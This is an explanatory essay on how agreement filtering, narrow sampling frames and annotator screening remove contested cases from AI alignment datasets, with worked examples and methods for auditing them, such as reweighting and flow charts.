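# Selection Effects That Hide Hard Cases in Alignment Training and Evaluation Data

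## How cleaning a dataset can remove its hard cases

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases in a sample differ systematically from the cases it is meant to represent. It affects surveys that only willing people answer and drug trials that the sickest patients leave early. It also affects the datasets used in AI alignment, the work of making AI models act in line with human intentions and values. These datasets consist of examples that people have labelled, such as by marking which of two replies is better, whether a message is unsafe, or whether an action is wrong. Builders usually clean a dataset before they release it, commonly by removing the examples on which the labellers disagreed.

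Cleaning a dataset removes errors, such as misclicks and misread instructions, but it also removes hard cases, meaning questions that competent and attentive people answer differently. A model trained on the cleaned data sees few hard cases, and a test that uses the data hardly covers them. A high score on such a test can be accurate and still apply to a narrower range of questions than readers suppose.

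### How people label the data

Much of the training on human values starts from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two model responses, and a person's judgment of which is better. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and because nobody can put human values into a formula. The annotator typically rates the pair on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so no way to record a tie. Developers commonly reduce the rating to A or B before training.

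Those choices train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Developers then use the scores to train the model that the public talks to. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes the usual method for training the reward model. If z is the preferred response's score minus the other's, the reward model estimates the chance that a person makes this choice as 1/(1 + e^−z), so a z of 0 means 50% and a z of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

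That rule doesn't account for how many people preferred each choice. Gooding and Mansoor show two pairs of summaries from an existing dataset. The 22 annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair and all picked the same summary on the other. Once each pair is labeled with a single winner, both pairs push the scores apart in the same way.

For safety judgments, annotators read a message or an exchange and label it safe or unsafe, often under a written policy. Developers use these labels as training data, as reward signals and in evaluations, according to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Moral scenarios usually consist of a sentence of context and two possible actions. The MoralChoice dataset has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios and 680 high-ambiguity ones, according to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*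 (2026). *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reprints examples of both kinds. In a low-ambiguity scenario, a lifeguard sees someone struggling in the water and can swim out or ignore them. In a high-ambiguity one, a soldier has orders to take a sniper's nest with civilians nearby and can throw a grenade or hold back.

Any of these labels can also be used in a benchmark, a fixed set of items with an answer key. A model's score is the share of items on which its answer matches the key. When models write free text, an LLM judge (a language model that grades in place of people) often decides whether the answer matches. An answer key normally has room for only one answer per item, which creates pressure to filter out items that don't have a single clear answer.

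### Why builders filter for agreement

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful version of this reasoning. The benchmark tests whether an assistant that remembers a user's taste for jokes and emojis leaves them out of, say, a letter to a tax agent. Three annotators judged each candidate item, and the team kept only the items on which all three agreed. This is an agreement threshold, a rule that keeps an item only if enough of its panel (the annotators who label it) give the same answer. The rule removed 5.7% of the candidates, mostly borderline ones. For instance, one reader might find a distinctive layout helpful in a formal letter, while another might find it improper.

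The team's reason was a good one, since borderline judgments would make the benchmark's errors hard to interpret. If a third of careful people would have used the layout, marking a model wrong for using it reveals little. But the 5.7% covers only the last filter. The team had already cut its list of situations from 49 to 39. It dropped a message to an ex-partner about shared responsibilities, for example, because the right tone depends on the relationship.

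*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long research reports, had three annotators with doctorates rank the reports for each task. Their initial agreement was 63%, and discussion raised it to about 85%. The benchmark discarded the cases that stayed unresolved, on the grounds that the reports might have different merits and no clear winner. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for detecting false claims in model output, dropped every sample on which two labelling models disagreed about any claim, in order "to avoid biasing the evaluation of future methods". A wrong answer key does mark good systems down, but dropping the samples replaces that bias with a selection effect, and which of the two is worse depends on what the samples were.

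The filters rest on an assumption, described in *Whose Gold?* (2026), that annotators are noisy instruments that measure a single quantity. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write it as an equation borrowed from survey research, in which each observed label equals the item's true label plus an error. Where this assumption holds, disagreement is error, and a filter removes it. For value-laden tasks, Chew and colleagues extend the model so that the true label can differ between annotators, who can then disagree without any of them having made a mistake.

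### Contested, difficult and mislabelled items

A contested item is one on which competent, attentive annotators give different answers, and would still do so if asked again. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark that departs from usual practice by deliberately collecting ambiguous dilemmas, includes one about whether a guest should tell a friend that the meal they took trouble over is unappealing. Thoughtful people would disagree about this today and would still disagree next month.

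A difficult item has an agreed answer that many people get wrong. Chew and colleagues give the example of the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. An annotator with medical knowledge marks it true every time, while one without that knowledge may mark it false every time. Their disagreement is consistent, but it can be resolved by checking a textbook.

A mislabelled item has a wrong label that careful annotators would correct. In Chew and colleagues' example, a tired annotator judges the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, marking it true on one occasion and false on the next.

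From here on, "hard case" means a contested or borderline item, not a merely difficult one. A vote count does not show the difference, because any of the items above can split a panel of three annotators two to one, and a unanimity rule then removes it. Oesterling and colleagues similarly separate disagreements by cause. Some annotators misunderstand the task, which calls for quality control; some policies are vague, which calls for a clearer policy; and some people hold different values, which calls for deliberation. A vague ban on "offensive language", for example, does not settle whether a teacher may quote some. Such an item stays contested until somebody rewrites the policy, and doing so is a choice about values.

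The share of disagreement that is plain error varies a good deal. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite a study of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the study attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure annotation error. If a rule discarded every disputed pair, more than three quarters of the pairs it removed would have some other source of disagreement. Safety data can be less clear-cut. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), people checked ready-made labels on synthetic text. They endorsed 91.0% of the "harmful" labels but only 65.3% of the "benign" ones. Some disputes came from faulty samples and others from different readings of the instructions, so a filter would have removed some real errors.

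### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is misleadingly high whenever one label is much more common than the other, because two people who mark nearly everything "safe" will give the same label to most items even if they disagree about the rest.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce given how often each annotator uses each label, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

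κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 replies, and each marks 10 unsafe and 90 safe. They agree on 4 of the unsafe replies and 84 of the safe ones, so observed agreement is 0.88. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

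Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with ordered scales on which small disagreements should count for less than large ones.

A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean the annotators were careless. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas. Two of the three pairs of annotators agreed on which action to take 65% of the time in one set of judgments, for a kappa of 0.30. The same three people scored 0.92, on a version of kappa for more than two annotators, when judging whether the outcome was good for the person in the story. They were plainly paying attention but disagreed on the moral question. The 65% agreement here gives almost the same kappa as the 88% in the worked example, which is why *How I Aligned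 Your Model* reports both percent agreement and kappa.

High agreement between annotators deserves suspicion in a filtered dataset. In *MUCH*, kappa between human annotators rose from 0.797 to 0.922 after filtering. The filter had removed many of the samples that people disagree on, so the rise is little evidence of the annotators' skill.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. If spilled coffee ruins a random stack of forms from a paper survey of incomes, the incomes on those forms are missing completely at random. The sample shrinks, but the loss doesn't bias its average.

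Now suppose that the form records age and that young people skip the income question more often, but that within each age group skipping is unrelated to income. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a misleading name because the gaps follow a pattern. Since age explains the pattern, an analyst can correct the average by giving more weight to the young people who did answer.

In the third case, people skip the question because their income is high. The data are missing not at random, meaning that whether an income is missing depends on the income itself. The average of the recorded incomes is too low within every age group, and we can't tell from the forms by how much.

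An agreement threshold normally produces this third kind. For each item, consider the share of all competent annotators who would give the majority answer. Items with a share near 100% nearly always pass the threshold, while items near 50% seldom do (a later section gives the probabilities). Nobody observes this share directly, and dataset builders normally release neither the removed items nor the votes on them. A model also tends to match the majority less often where people are divided. Because the share affects both whether an item is removed and how likely the model is to get it wrong, the remaining items are a poor guide to the removed ones.

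Whether cleaning hides a dataset's hard cases depends partly on what its builders publish. If they release the removed items with every vote, anyone can see why those items were removed and run a model on them.

### A pool of 1,000 items

Suppose a dataset's builders collect a candidate pool of 1,000 items before applying any filter. Of these, 700 are clear, and a model answers 95% of them correctly. The other 300 are contested, so a very large panel votes on each one, and the majority answer counts as correct. The model matches the majority on 60% of these items.

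| | Clear items right | Contested items right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 665 of 700 | 180 of 300 | 845 of 1,000 (84.5%) |
| After removing 200 contested items at random | 665 of 700 | 60 of 100 | 725 of 800 (90.6%) |

Cleaning has split the dataset's 1,000 items into a retained set of 800 and a discard pile of 200. The model's score has risen by six points, although the model has not changed.

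Filtering can also reverse the ranking of two models. If a second model gets 92% of the clear items and 75% of the contested ones right, it beats the first model on the full pool, 86.9% to 84.5%, but loses on the retained set, 89.9% to 90.6%. Anyone choosing between them by the published score would pick the model that does worse on the full pool.

An analyst who knew that 30% of the pool was contested, and could tell which of the remaining items were contested, could recover the full-pool score exactly: 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%. This works because the example removes contested items at random. A real threshold tends to remove the most contested items first. Suppose the model is right on 55% of the 200 contested items that were removed and 70% of the 100 that were kept. The full-pool score is still 84.5%, but the score on the retained set is now 91.9%, and the same correction gives 87.5%.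 That estimate is three points too high because the data are missing not at random.

A score of 60% on contested items can be reasonable. When a panel splits 60 to 40, a randomly chosen member agrees with the majority only 60% of the time. A builder could fairly call 90.6% the better measure of competence on mostly settled questions. But that figure is misleading when readers apply it to the target population, the cases the dataset is supposed to support conclusions about, because nearly a third of those cases are contested.

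### Publication bias

The scientific literature has the same problem in the form of publication bias, where a study's result affects whether anyone publishes it. The statistician Theodore Sterling described the effect in 1959, and the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named it the file drawer problem in 1979, after the drawers where researchers leave disappointing results. By one estimate, papers with statistically significant results are three times as likely to be published as papers without them. A reader who averages the published studies gets an answer that is too favourable, even if every study is sound.

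The antidepressant reboxetine shows how publication bias can distort evidence and how attempts to correct for it can be disputed. Many European countries approved the drug based on positive trials. In a 2010 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of other studies, researchers concluded that the drug did not work and that publication bias explained its good record. A year later, another team reanalyzed the original data, found flaws in the 2010 analysis and judged the drug effective in severe depression.

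Filtering a dataset by votes closely resembles publication bias, in which studies go missing because of their results. In both cases, what remains is tidier than what existed. Medicine has spent decades developing remedies, including the funnel plot, which sets estimates against their precision to look for gaps, and the selection model, which estimates each result's chance of being kept. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals also announced that they would refuse company-sponsored drug trials that had not been registered at the outset, so researchers can now check the published record against a register. Alignment datasets lack a comparable register, but the team that ran the filter has usually had access to all the discarded items, an advantage over researchers looking for unpublished studies.

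### The order of an audit

An auditor of a filtered dataset first checks which items could have entered it. Builders draw items from a sampling frame, a list or source that may leave out part of the target population, and later counts can't reveal that loss. The auditor then counts the items each filter removed and reads all or a sample of them, because 200 mislabelled items and 200 contested ones produce the same count but call for opposite judgments. Only then can the auditor estimate the result on the full pool. In the example above, the pool held 1,000 items and filtering removed 200, all of them contested. The estimated score on the full pool is 84.5%, while the builders would have published 90.6%.

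Published papers seldom report everything an outsider would need. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the reported details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave the number of annotated items for 86.0% of the tasks, but released the annotators' guidelines for only 34.1% and described any training for only 18.7%. They also often left out agreement values and how the team settled disagreements. The study's own hand-labelled reference set kept 41 of 61 papers, and one reason for exclusion was that annotators could not agree on how many tasks a paper contained. The study reports the count and the reasons for exclusion, so readers can at least see that cases were removed.

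Preference data are even less open. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Only the developers can count and read what they removed from such data, so outsiders have to infer what is missing from patterns in what remains.

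## Checking which cases could enter the dataset at all

A telephone survey misses everyone who has no telephone, however carefully the interviewers work. The list of numbers is the survey's sampling frame, and coverage error is a mismatch between that frame and the target population. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts et al., 2024) divides coverage error into undercoverage, where the frame lacks members of the population, and overcoverage, where it includes cases from outside the population. Undercoverage is the greater danger for hard cases, because the missing cases don't appear even among the discarded items.

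The bias equals the share of the population outside the frame, multiplied by the difference between the average inside and the average outside. Suppose that 20% of the questions people put to an assistant lie outside a benchmark's frame, and that a model handles 90% of the questions inside it well but only 60% of those outside. Even a random sample from the frame then gives a score that is 0.2 × (90 − 60) = 6 points too high. A larger sample from the same frame won't reduce this bias, and nobody can estimate the 20% or the 60% from the dataset alone.

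### Coverage as part of total error

Survey methodologists treat coverage as one part of total survey error, a framework for tracing every way a published figure can differ from the truth. *TED-On* (2019) adapts the framework to online material such as tweets. It separates errors in what researchers record about each case from representation errors, which concern which cases they have. Representation errors arise from coverage, sampling, nonresponse and faulty adjustment. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), the more theoretical work in statistics and machine learning mostly leaves out uncertainty from the design and collection of a dataset.

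*A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) puts coverage and measurement into one formula. It concerns people whom a census misses or records at the wrong address, but it carries over to labelled items. For each item in the target population, let I be 1 if the dataset contains the item and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if its label is wrong. The item's error is

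E = (1 − I) + I × D

If a dataset contains 90 of the 100 items in a population, and 9 of those 90 are mislabelled, the total error is 10 missing items plus 9 mislabelled ones, or 19. Suppose a filter then removes 8 of the mislabelled items and 12 contested items with acceptable labels. Label accuracy inside the dataset rises from 90% to almost 99%, but the total error also rises, to 30 missing items plus 1 mislabelled one, or 31. Removing the mislabelled items doesn't lower the total, because each one only changes from wrong to missing. To lower it, the builders would have to correct the labels.

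The formula weights a missing item and a wrong one equally. That suits a census better than a training set, where a wrong label may do more harm than a missing item. The formula also assumes that every item has a correct label.

### How to audit a frame

1. State the target population precisely enough to decide whether a given case belongs to it. "Human values" fails this test, while "requests that adults in Britain send to a general-purpose assistant" passes. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half relied on a contested definition of what they measured, or on none.
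2. Reconstruct the frame from the paper, the code and the data. This means finding the sources, dates, languages, search terms, templates and consent rules, any instructions given to a model that wrote items, and the tests that annotators had to pass.
3. List what that frame cannot contain.
4. Draw an independent sample from the target population by a route that avoids those limits. For a dataset built from hashtags, this could be a random sample of all public posts.
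5. Have annotators label the new sample with the original instructions and panel size. Mix in items from the dataset, unmarked, so that a change of annotators does not pass for a difference between items.
6. Compare how often the panels agree on each set. With panels of five, compare the shares that split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. If 10% of one set and 15% of the other are contested, an auditor needs about 700 items from each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

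Reading tens of thousands of items to draw up the list in step 3 is slow. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that covers more than 20 suites of benchmarks. A user describes a use in plain words, a language model turns the description into sample test questions, and the tool returns the closest existing items after another model discards the irrelevant ones. The tool found far fewer items for "programming in Go" than for "programming in Python". An auditor could compare "advice on caring for a parent" with "advice on whether to stop caring for a parent" in the same way. The tool misses some relevant items, so an empty result is a reason to look further but doesn't prove a gap.

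### Items that never reach an annotator

Some dataset builders exclude hard topics openly. The ETHICS dataset, a collection of moral scenarios, omits dilemmas by design, and an auditor can find this rule by reading the paper. Exclusions that result from how the items were sourced are harder to notice.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 before ChatGPT, is a well-documented example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the user prompts came only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models. The team left out prompts from customers' finished products because it was easier to get informed consent on the Playground. An automatic classifier labeled about 96% of the prompts as English. In the reward model's training set, 7.7% of prompts asked for opinionated content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. These shares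 may fairly reflect what Playground users wanted in those years, but they left the reward model with few moral questions to learn from, even before anyone applied an agreement filter.

Search terms and templates further limit which cases can enter a dataset. A hashtag search finds people who use the common name for a public argument but misses those who discuss the same subject in other words. A template such as "Is it wrong to X?" leaves out the circumstances that make many moral questions hard.

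Developers increasingly use models to produce alignment data, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five AI companies have disclosed about their methods. An instruction that asks the model for harmful requests and harmless ones has no category for requests in between. If a model also supplies the labels, each item has a single answer, and disagreement appears only if people check. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark labeled by a language model, reports such a check. Each sampled item, drawn from 13 language settings, went to ten people along with the safety rule that applied. Individual judgments matched the benchmark's label 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% for model responses. Some of the mismatches must be mistakes by the model or the annotators, but a user who sees only the labels would not know there were any mismatches.

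### Annotators who already agree with the researchers

The choice of labellers can also remove disagreement from a dataset. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested applicants on text it considered sensitive, meaning text that might arouse strong negative feelings, such as political or judgmental content. The researchers labelled this text and ranked model responses themselves, then measured how often each applicant agreed with them on each task. They also scored the applicants' own replies to sensitive prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups the applicants felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs at 75% agreement on sensitive content and on rankings.

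That account describes past practice. Chalkidis found no further information on annotator selection in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 through GPT-5. Companies also differed at the time, and an Anthropic team wrote in 2022 that it did not filter its workers by agreement.

Projects still screen annotators by their agreement with reference judgments. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta required applicants to agree with its criteria on 80% of the answers in a test that included sensitive topics, and to match its team's preferences in another test. In *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, outside annotators could continue only if their agreement with expert labels reached a set threshold. Prompts on controversial topics went only to specially trained annotators from NASK, one of the project's members, partly to spare the others distressing material. As a result, the narrowest group of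 annotators judged the most contested prompts. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, crowd workers had to match the preset risk label on at least 8 of 10 conversations, and 24 of 33 passed. The pass rate doesn't show whether the other nine were careless or had a different view of what harms a student.

Suppose that half of all applicants share the researchers' outlook and match their labels on 85% of sensitive items, while the other half match on 65%. The test has 20 items and a pass mark of 15. About 93% of the like-minded applicants pass and 25% of the others do, so like-minded people make up 79% of the workforce. On a question where the two groups give opposite answers, a panel of three applicants would be unanimous a quarter of the time, but a panel of three who passed would be unanimous about half the time. The question would often look settled, and publishing every vote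 would not reveal the disagreement that the test removed.

Screening by agreement doesn't always produce a more uniform workforce. Ouyang and colleagues also hired people who had not taken the screening test, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. An auditor should therefore give the same items to an unscreened panel and measure the difference.

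Testing applicants is useful because some will click at random and others will miss a veiled threat, but the choice of test items matters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs and only 65% on the hardest. A 75% cutoff on pairs that hard would exclude many of the researchers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes checking annotators with preference questions whose answers are highly certain. A wrong answer to one of these suggests inattention, whereas on a contested question it may only reflect a different opinion.

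Some teams keep screening annotators after hiring them. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of political sentiment during Bangladesh's July uprising, annotators needed a kappa of at least 0.65 to start. If their agreement later fell too low, the team paused their work and retrained them on the relevant ambiguous cases. But the team kept both original labels for every comment that went to a senior reviewer, so an auditor can still find the disagreement that remained after training.

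### Choosing tweets by predicted agreement

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, set out to collect contested items. They gathered English tweets from 2020 that contained hashtags or keywords about Covid-19, the US election or Black Lives Matter, and drew 400,000 at random. Labelling a random sample of these would have spent most of the budget on plainly harmless tweets. The team therefore trained five slightly different classifiers on an older dataset of abusive language and had each mark every tweet as offensive or not. All five agreed on about 92% of the tweets. They split 4–1 on 5% and 3–2 on 3%.

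The team then planned to label 11,700 tweets, with equal numbers from each of those three groups and equal numbers that the classifiers had marked offensive and inoffensive. Five US crowd workers judged each tweet. Every batch included a tweet on which three linguists had agreed, and the team discarded the batch if the worker mislabeled that tweet. It also discarded all the work of anyone below 70% accuracy on these checks. That left 10,753 tweets with five judgments each.

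The workers split 3–2 on 28.5% of the tweets. Many of these tweets lacked context, expressed anger at nobody in particular or asked rhetorical questions, and the team concluded that most of the splits reflected real differences of interpretation. An experiment partly supported this conclusion. A classifier trained on the majority labels of 900 of the 3–2 tweets reached an F1 score of 0.639. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that get flagged, and a perfect score is 1.) F1 fell to 0.505 when coin flips replaced the majority labels, so the votes were not random.

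Another result supports filtering, since adding contested tweets to the training data did not improve one classifier overall. Its F1 was 0.746 when trained on 900 tweets that annotators labelled unanimously, and 0.745 when the training data also included 900 tweets on which they split 4–1 and 900 on which they split 3–2.

### Reweighting the sample

The 28.5% disagreement rate applies only to the tweets the team chose, which include far more that divided the classifiers, and far more that the classifiers called offensive, than a random draw would. Reweighting corrects for this by multiplying each group's rate of 3–2 splits by the group's share of the original 400,000 and adding the results.

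| Classifier votes | Share of all tweets | Annotated tweets | Workers split 3–2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0, not offensive | about 83% | 1,925 | 158 (8.2%) | 6.8 points |
| 5–0, offensive | about 9% | 2,097 | 699 (33.3%) | 3.0 points |
| 4–1, either way | 5% | 3,360 | 1,064 (31.7%) | 1.6 points |
| 3–2, either way | 3% | 3,371 | 1,141 (33.8%) | 1.0 points |
| All | 100% | 10,753 | 3,062 (28.5%) | 12.4 points |

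The paper gives only the combined 92% for the unanimous groups. The split into 83% and 9% is inferred, and it closely reproduces the paper's estimate of how many tweets people would unanimously call offensive. The total of 12.4% matches the paper's projection and is less than half the raw rate. The correction makes each annotated tweet in the top row count almost five times as much as in the raw sample, and each tweet that split the classifiers 3–2 count a tenth as much. It also lowers the share of tweets that most workers found offensive from 31% to 11.4%.

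The table also shows a weakness in using models to find hard cases. All five classifiers labeled more than half of the contested tweets inoffensive (6.8 points of the 12.4). The classifiers disagreed on only about a fifth of the contested tweets. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a safety dataset whose builders sent people only the prompts to which a group of models gave an average probability between 0.35 and 0.65. This efficiently finds prompts that are hard for the models, but if those models behave like Leonardelli's classifiers, it misses most of the prompts that people disagree about. The builders also assigned each slice of that probability range to one annotator, so there are few votes to compare apart from those on a shared pilot of 30 prompts.

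Reweighting only works for tweets that had some chance of selection. It can't correct for the absence of tweets without any of the hashtags or keywords, because those tweets could not have been selected.

### Comparing a benchmark with its population

Leonardelli and colleagues used the corrected figures to examine OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive language. Most entries had scored above 0.90 on its English test, while the team's own classifiers reached about 0.75 on tweets balanced by annotator agreement. The team suspected that the test set contained few contested tweets, so it had five workers label 1,173 tweets from the set, 30% of the total.

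| Workers' votes | OffensEval sample | Projection for the 400,000 tweets | Average F1 of OffensEval entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 75.6% | 68.5% | 0.915 |
| 4–1 | 14.8% | 19.1% | 0.817 |
| 3–2 | 9.6% | 12.4% | 0.656 |

More than 90% of the test tweets had high or very high agreement. F1 scores, averaged over 81 of the 85 entries, fall steeply as agreement drops, so the high overall results are largely due to the number of high-agreement tweets. But the wider pool also consisted mostly of high-agreement tweets. The team took this as early evidence that disagreement may be naturally rare on Twitter, in which case the test set could have this makeup even if the benchmark's builders removed nothing.

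Splitting the paper's counts by majority label complicates that reading. Among tweets that most workers called offensive, 20% split 3–2 in the OffensEval sample, compared with 39% in the projection. Among inoffensive tweets, the figures are 6% and 9%. The overall rates look similar because OffensEval's builders deliberately collected more offensive tweets, which people dispute more often. Its offensive tweets are unusually clear-cut, which may be due to how the builders searched for them. The instructions may also be a cause, because the team told workers to count profanity as offensive when labelling the OffensEval sample but not when labelling its own tweets. A rule like that prevents many disagreements, and the study can't separate its effect from the frame's.

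The score of 0.656 also needs careful interpretation, because no classifier could match both the new majority labels and the official ones. The two differed on 75 of the 1,173 tweets, and half of those were 3–2 tweets, so the two sets of annotators reached opposite answers on about a third of the 3–2 tweets.

### Spectrum bias in medicine

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that studies of a medical test can misrepresent how well it works in practice if they include too narrow a range of patients, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Doctors now call this spectrum bias. It is common when researchers recruit the sick and the healthy separately, because they tend to get very sick patients and very healthy volunteers, whom almost any test can tell apart.

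Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give the example of ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. In one study that enrolled every eligible emergency patient in turn, clinicians' scans detected 70% of the clots and correctly cleared 89% of the patients without one. Studies that did not enrol patients in turn reported detecting 100% of clots and correctly clearing 91.8% to 100% of patients without one. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that those studies may have left out complex patients or ambiguous scans. The studies also differed in their patients and operators, so spectrum bias may not explain the whole gap.

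The bias doesn't always appear. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis, dropped four studies that had recruited separate control groups and found no material change in accuracy. But only five studies remained, and the estimated share of infections detected ranged from 59% to 92%.

The comparison with alignment data fails in one important way, because a contested item may have no true label. A patient either has a clot or does not, even if the best available scan gets it wrong, so adding difficult patients gives a truer estimate of how often the test is right. Adding contested items to a benchmark doesn't by itself show how often a model is right. The nearest medical equivalent is a patient whose reference test gives no clear answer. Pavlou and colleagues recommend reporting these patients in their own category instead of dropping them or counting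 them as "sick" or "healthy". A benchmark could also report contested items separately, with the model's answers beside the annotators' votes.

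## Counting the cases removed at each stage

After establishing which items could enter a dataset, an auditor counts how many left it at each step and why. Clinical trials have had a standard chart for this since 1996, when researchers and journal editors published the CONSORT reporting guideline. The chart shows how many people the researchers considered, turned away (with reasons), assigned to each treatment, lost from each group, and included in the final analysis. Many medical journals require it.

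A single total can hide a biased loss of cases. Suppose researchers give a drug to 100 patients and a placebo to 100 others, then publish results for 165 people. If 30 patients left the drug group because of side effects and five left the placebo group, the drug's results come only from people who could tolerate it. Readers can see this from a chart with a branch for each group, but not from the total of 165.

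PRISMA is a similar guideline for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. Reviewers report how many records their searches found, how many were duplicates, how many they screened out, how many they rejected after reading the full text and why, and how many they included. Dataset builders also collect a large pool, merge duplicates and reject items that fail written criteria.

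### A flow chart for datasets

A dataset's chart needs six counts: the items collected, those left after deduplication, those labelled, those removed because labellers disagreed, those removed for other reasons, and those released. If the number labelled minus both removal counts doesn't equal the number released, the record is missing a step.

Deduplication can remove hard cases. "I read my daughter's diary because I was worried" and "I read my daughter's diary because I was bored" differ by one word, so a loose similarity filter could treat them as duplicates and keep only the second, even though people would probably disagree more about the first.

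Items removed because annotators disagreed, for example in a two-to-one vote, need their own count because disagreement suggests that an item may be contested, unlike a defect such as a blurred image. This count is still a rough measure of contested items, since some disagreements are mistakes and some contested items are removed under other labels, such as "unclear".

This kind of count is easy to confuse with a funnel plot. *LG-Bench* (2026), which presents a life-sciences benchmark, describes a "funnel structure", and *OmniVCBench* (2026), which presents one for cell biology, has a "construction funnel". Both terms mean a series of shrinking counts that the builders took from their own records. Analysts who lack such records use a funnel plot to look for signs of missing results in the published ones.

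### ETHICS

*Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that tests whether models can predict widely shared moral judgments. The paper describes the dataset's filters in detail, so ETHICS is a good test of the chart. Crowd workers wrote most of the examples, and other workers then relabelled them.

| Task | What people judged | Rule for keeping an example |
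|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers agree |
| Deontology (duties) | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers agree |
| Commonsense morality, short | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | 4 of 5 workers agree |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character shows a certain trait | All 3 workers agree |
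| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | Most of 7 workers agree with every comparison in a set |
| Commonsense morality, long | Whether the author of a Reddit post was in the wrong | At least 100 votes, with 95% for one verdict |

Before anyone voted, the ETHICS team had already narrowed the cases by avoiding divisive topics, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and by asking the writers of the short scenarios for one act that was clearly wrong and one that was not. The long scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge them. The team removed highly political or sexual posts, kept edited posts out of the test sets, and discarded some of the remaining posts at random to balance the two verdicts. The ordinary test set went through an additional round of agreement filtering. The "Hard" in the name of the other test set, "Hard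 Test", refers to difficulty for two small language models, not to moral disagreement.

The Reddit rule is less strict than it looks because the team counted upvotes on comments that gave a verdict, and readers can see those comments before they vote. A 95% share of upvotes is therefore weaker evidence of consensus than agreement among 95% of people judging independently.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept about 1,000 divisive Reddit posts as a separate set, those on which each verdict had between 40% and 60% of the votes. In one, the poster had not consulted a girlfriend who wanted to leave town before accepting a promotion that meant staying for at least ten years. The team measured how often a model was less confident about a randomly chosen divisive post than about a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing would score 50%, and three language models of the time scored 56%, 58% and 69%.

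Posts with a majority between 60% and 95% are in neither set. This excludes posts with an ordinary amount of disagreement, such as one where 80% of the votes condemned the author and 20% defended them.

The paper doesn't give enough information to compute the share of examples that the filters removed. It reports the number of examples only after cleaning, and its datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, says that the team did not save the raw data and that the cleaning software was unavailable. The filters would have removed about 7% of a pool of 140,000 examples, or half of a pool of 260,000. An auditor could partly reconstruct the Reddit portion by collecting the forum's old posts again and counting those with at least 100 votes but less than 95% agreement. The result would be approximate, because votes have changed and people have deleted posts since 2020.

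The ETHICS datasheet warns against using the dataset for moral dilemmas or for scenarios on which people disagree significantly, so filtering out contested scenarios is not a defect. The missing count of removed scenarios still matters, because it would show how much of everyday morality the dataset covers. If half of the ordinary situations that workers wrote had failed to get four votes out of five, a high score on ETHICS would reflect a much smaller part of everyday morality than if 7% had failed.

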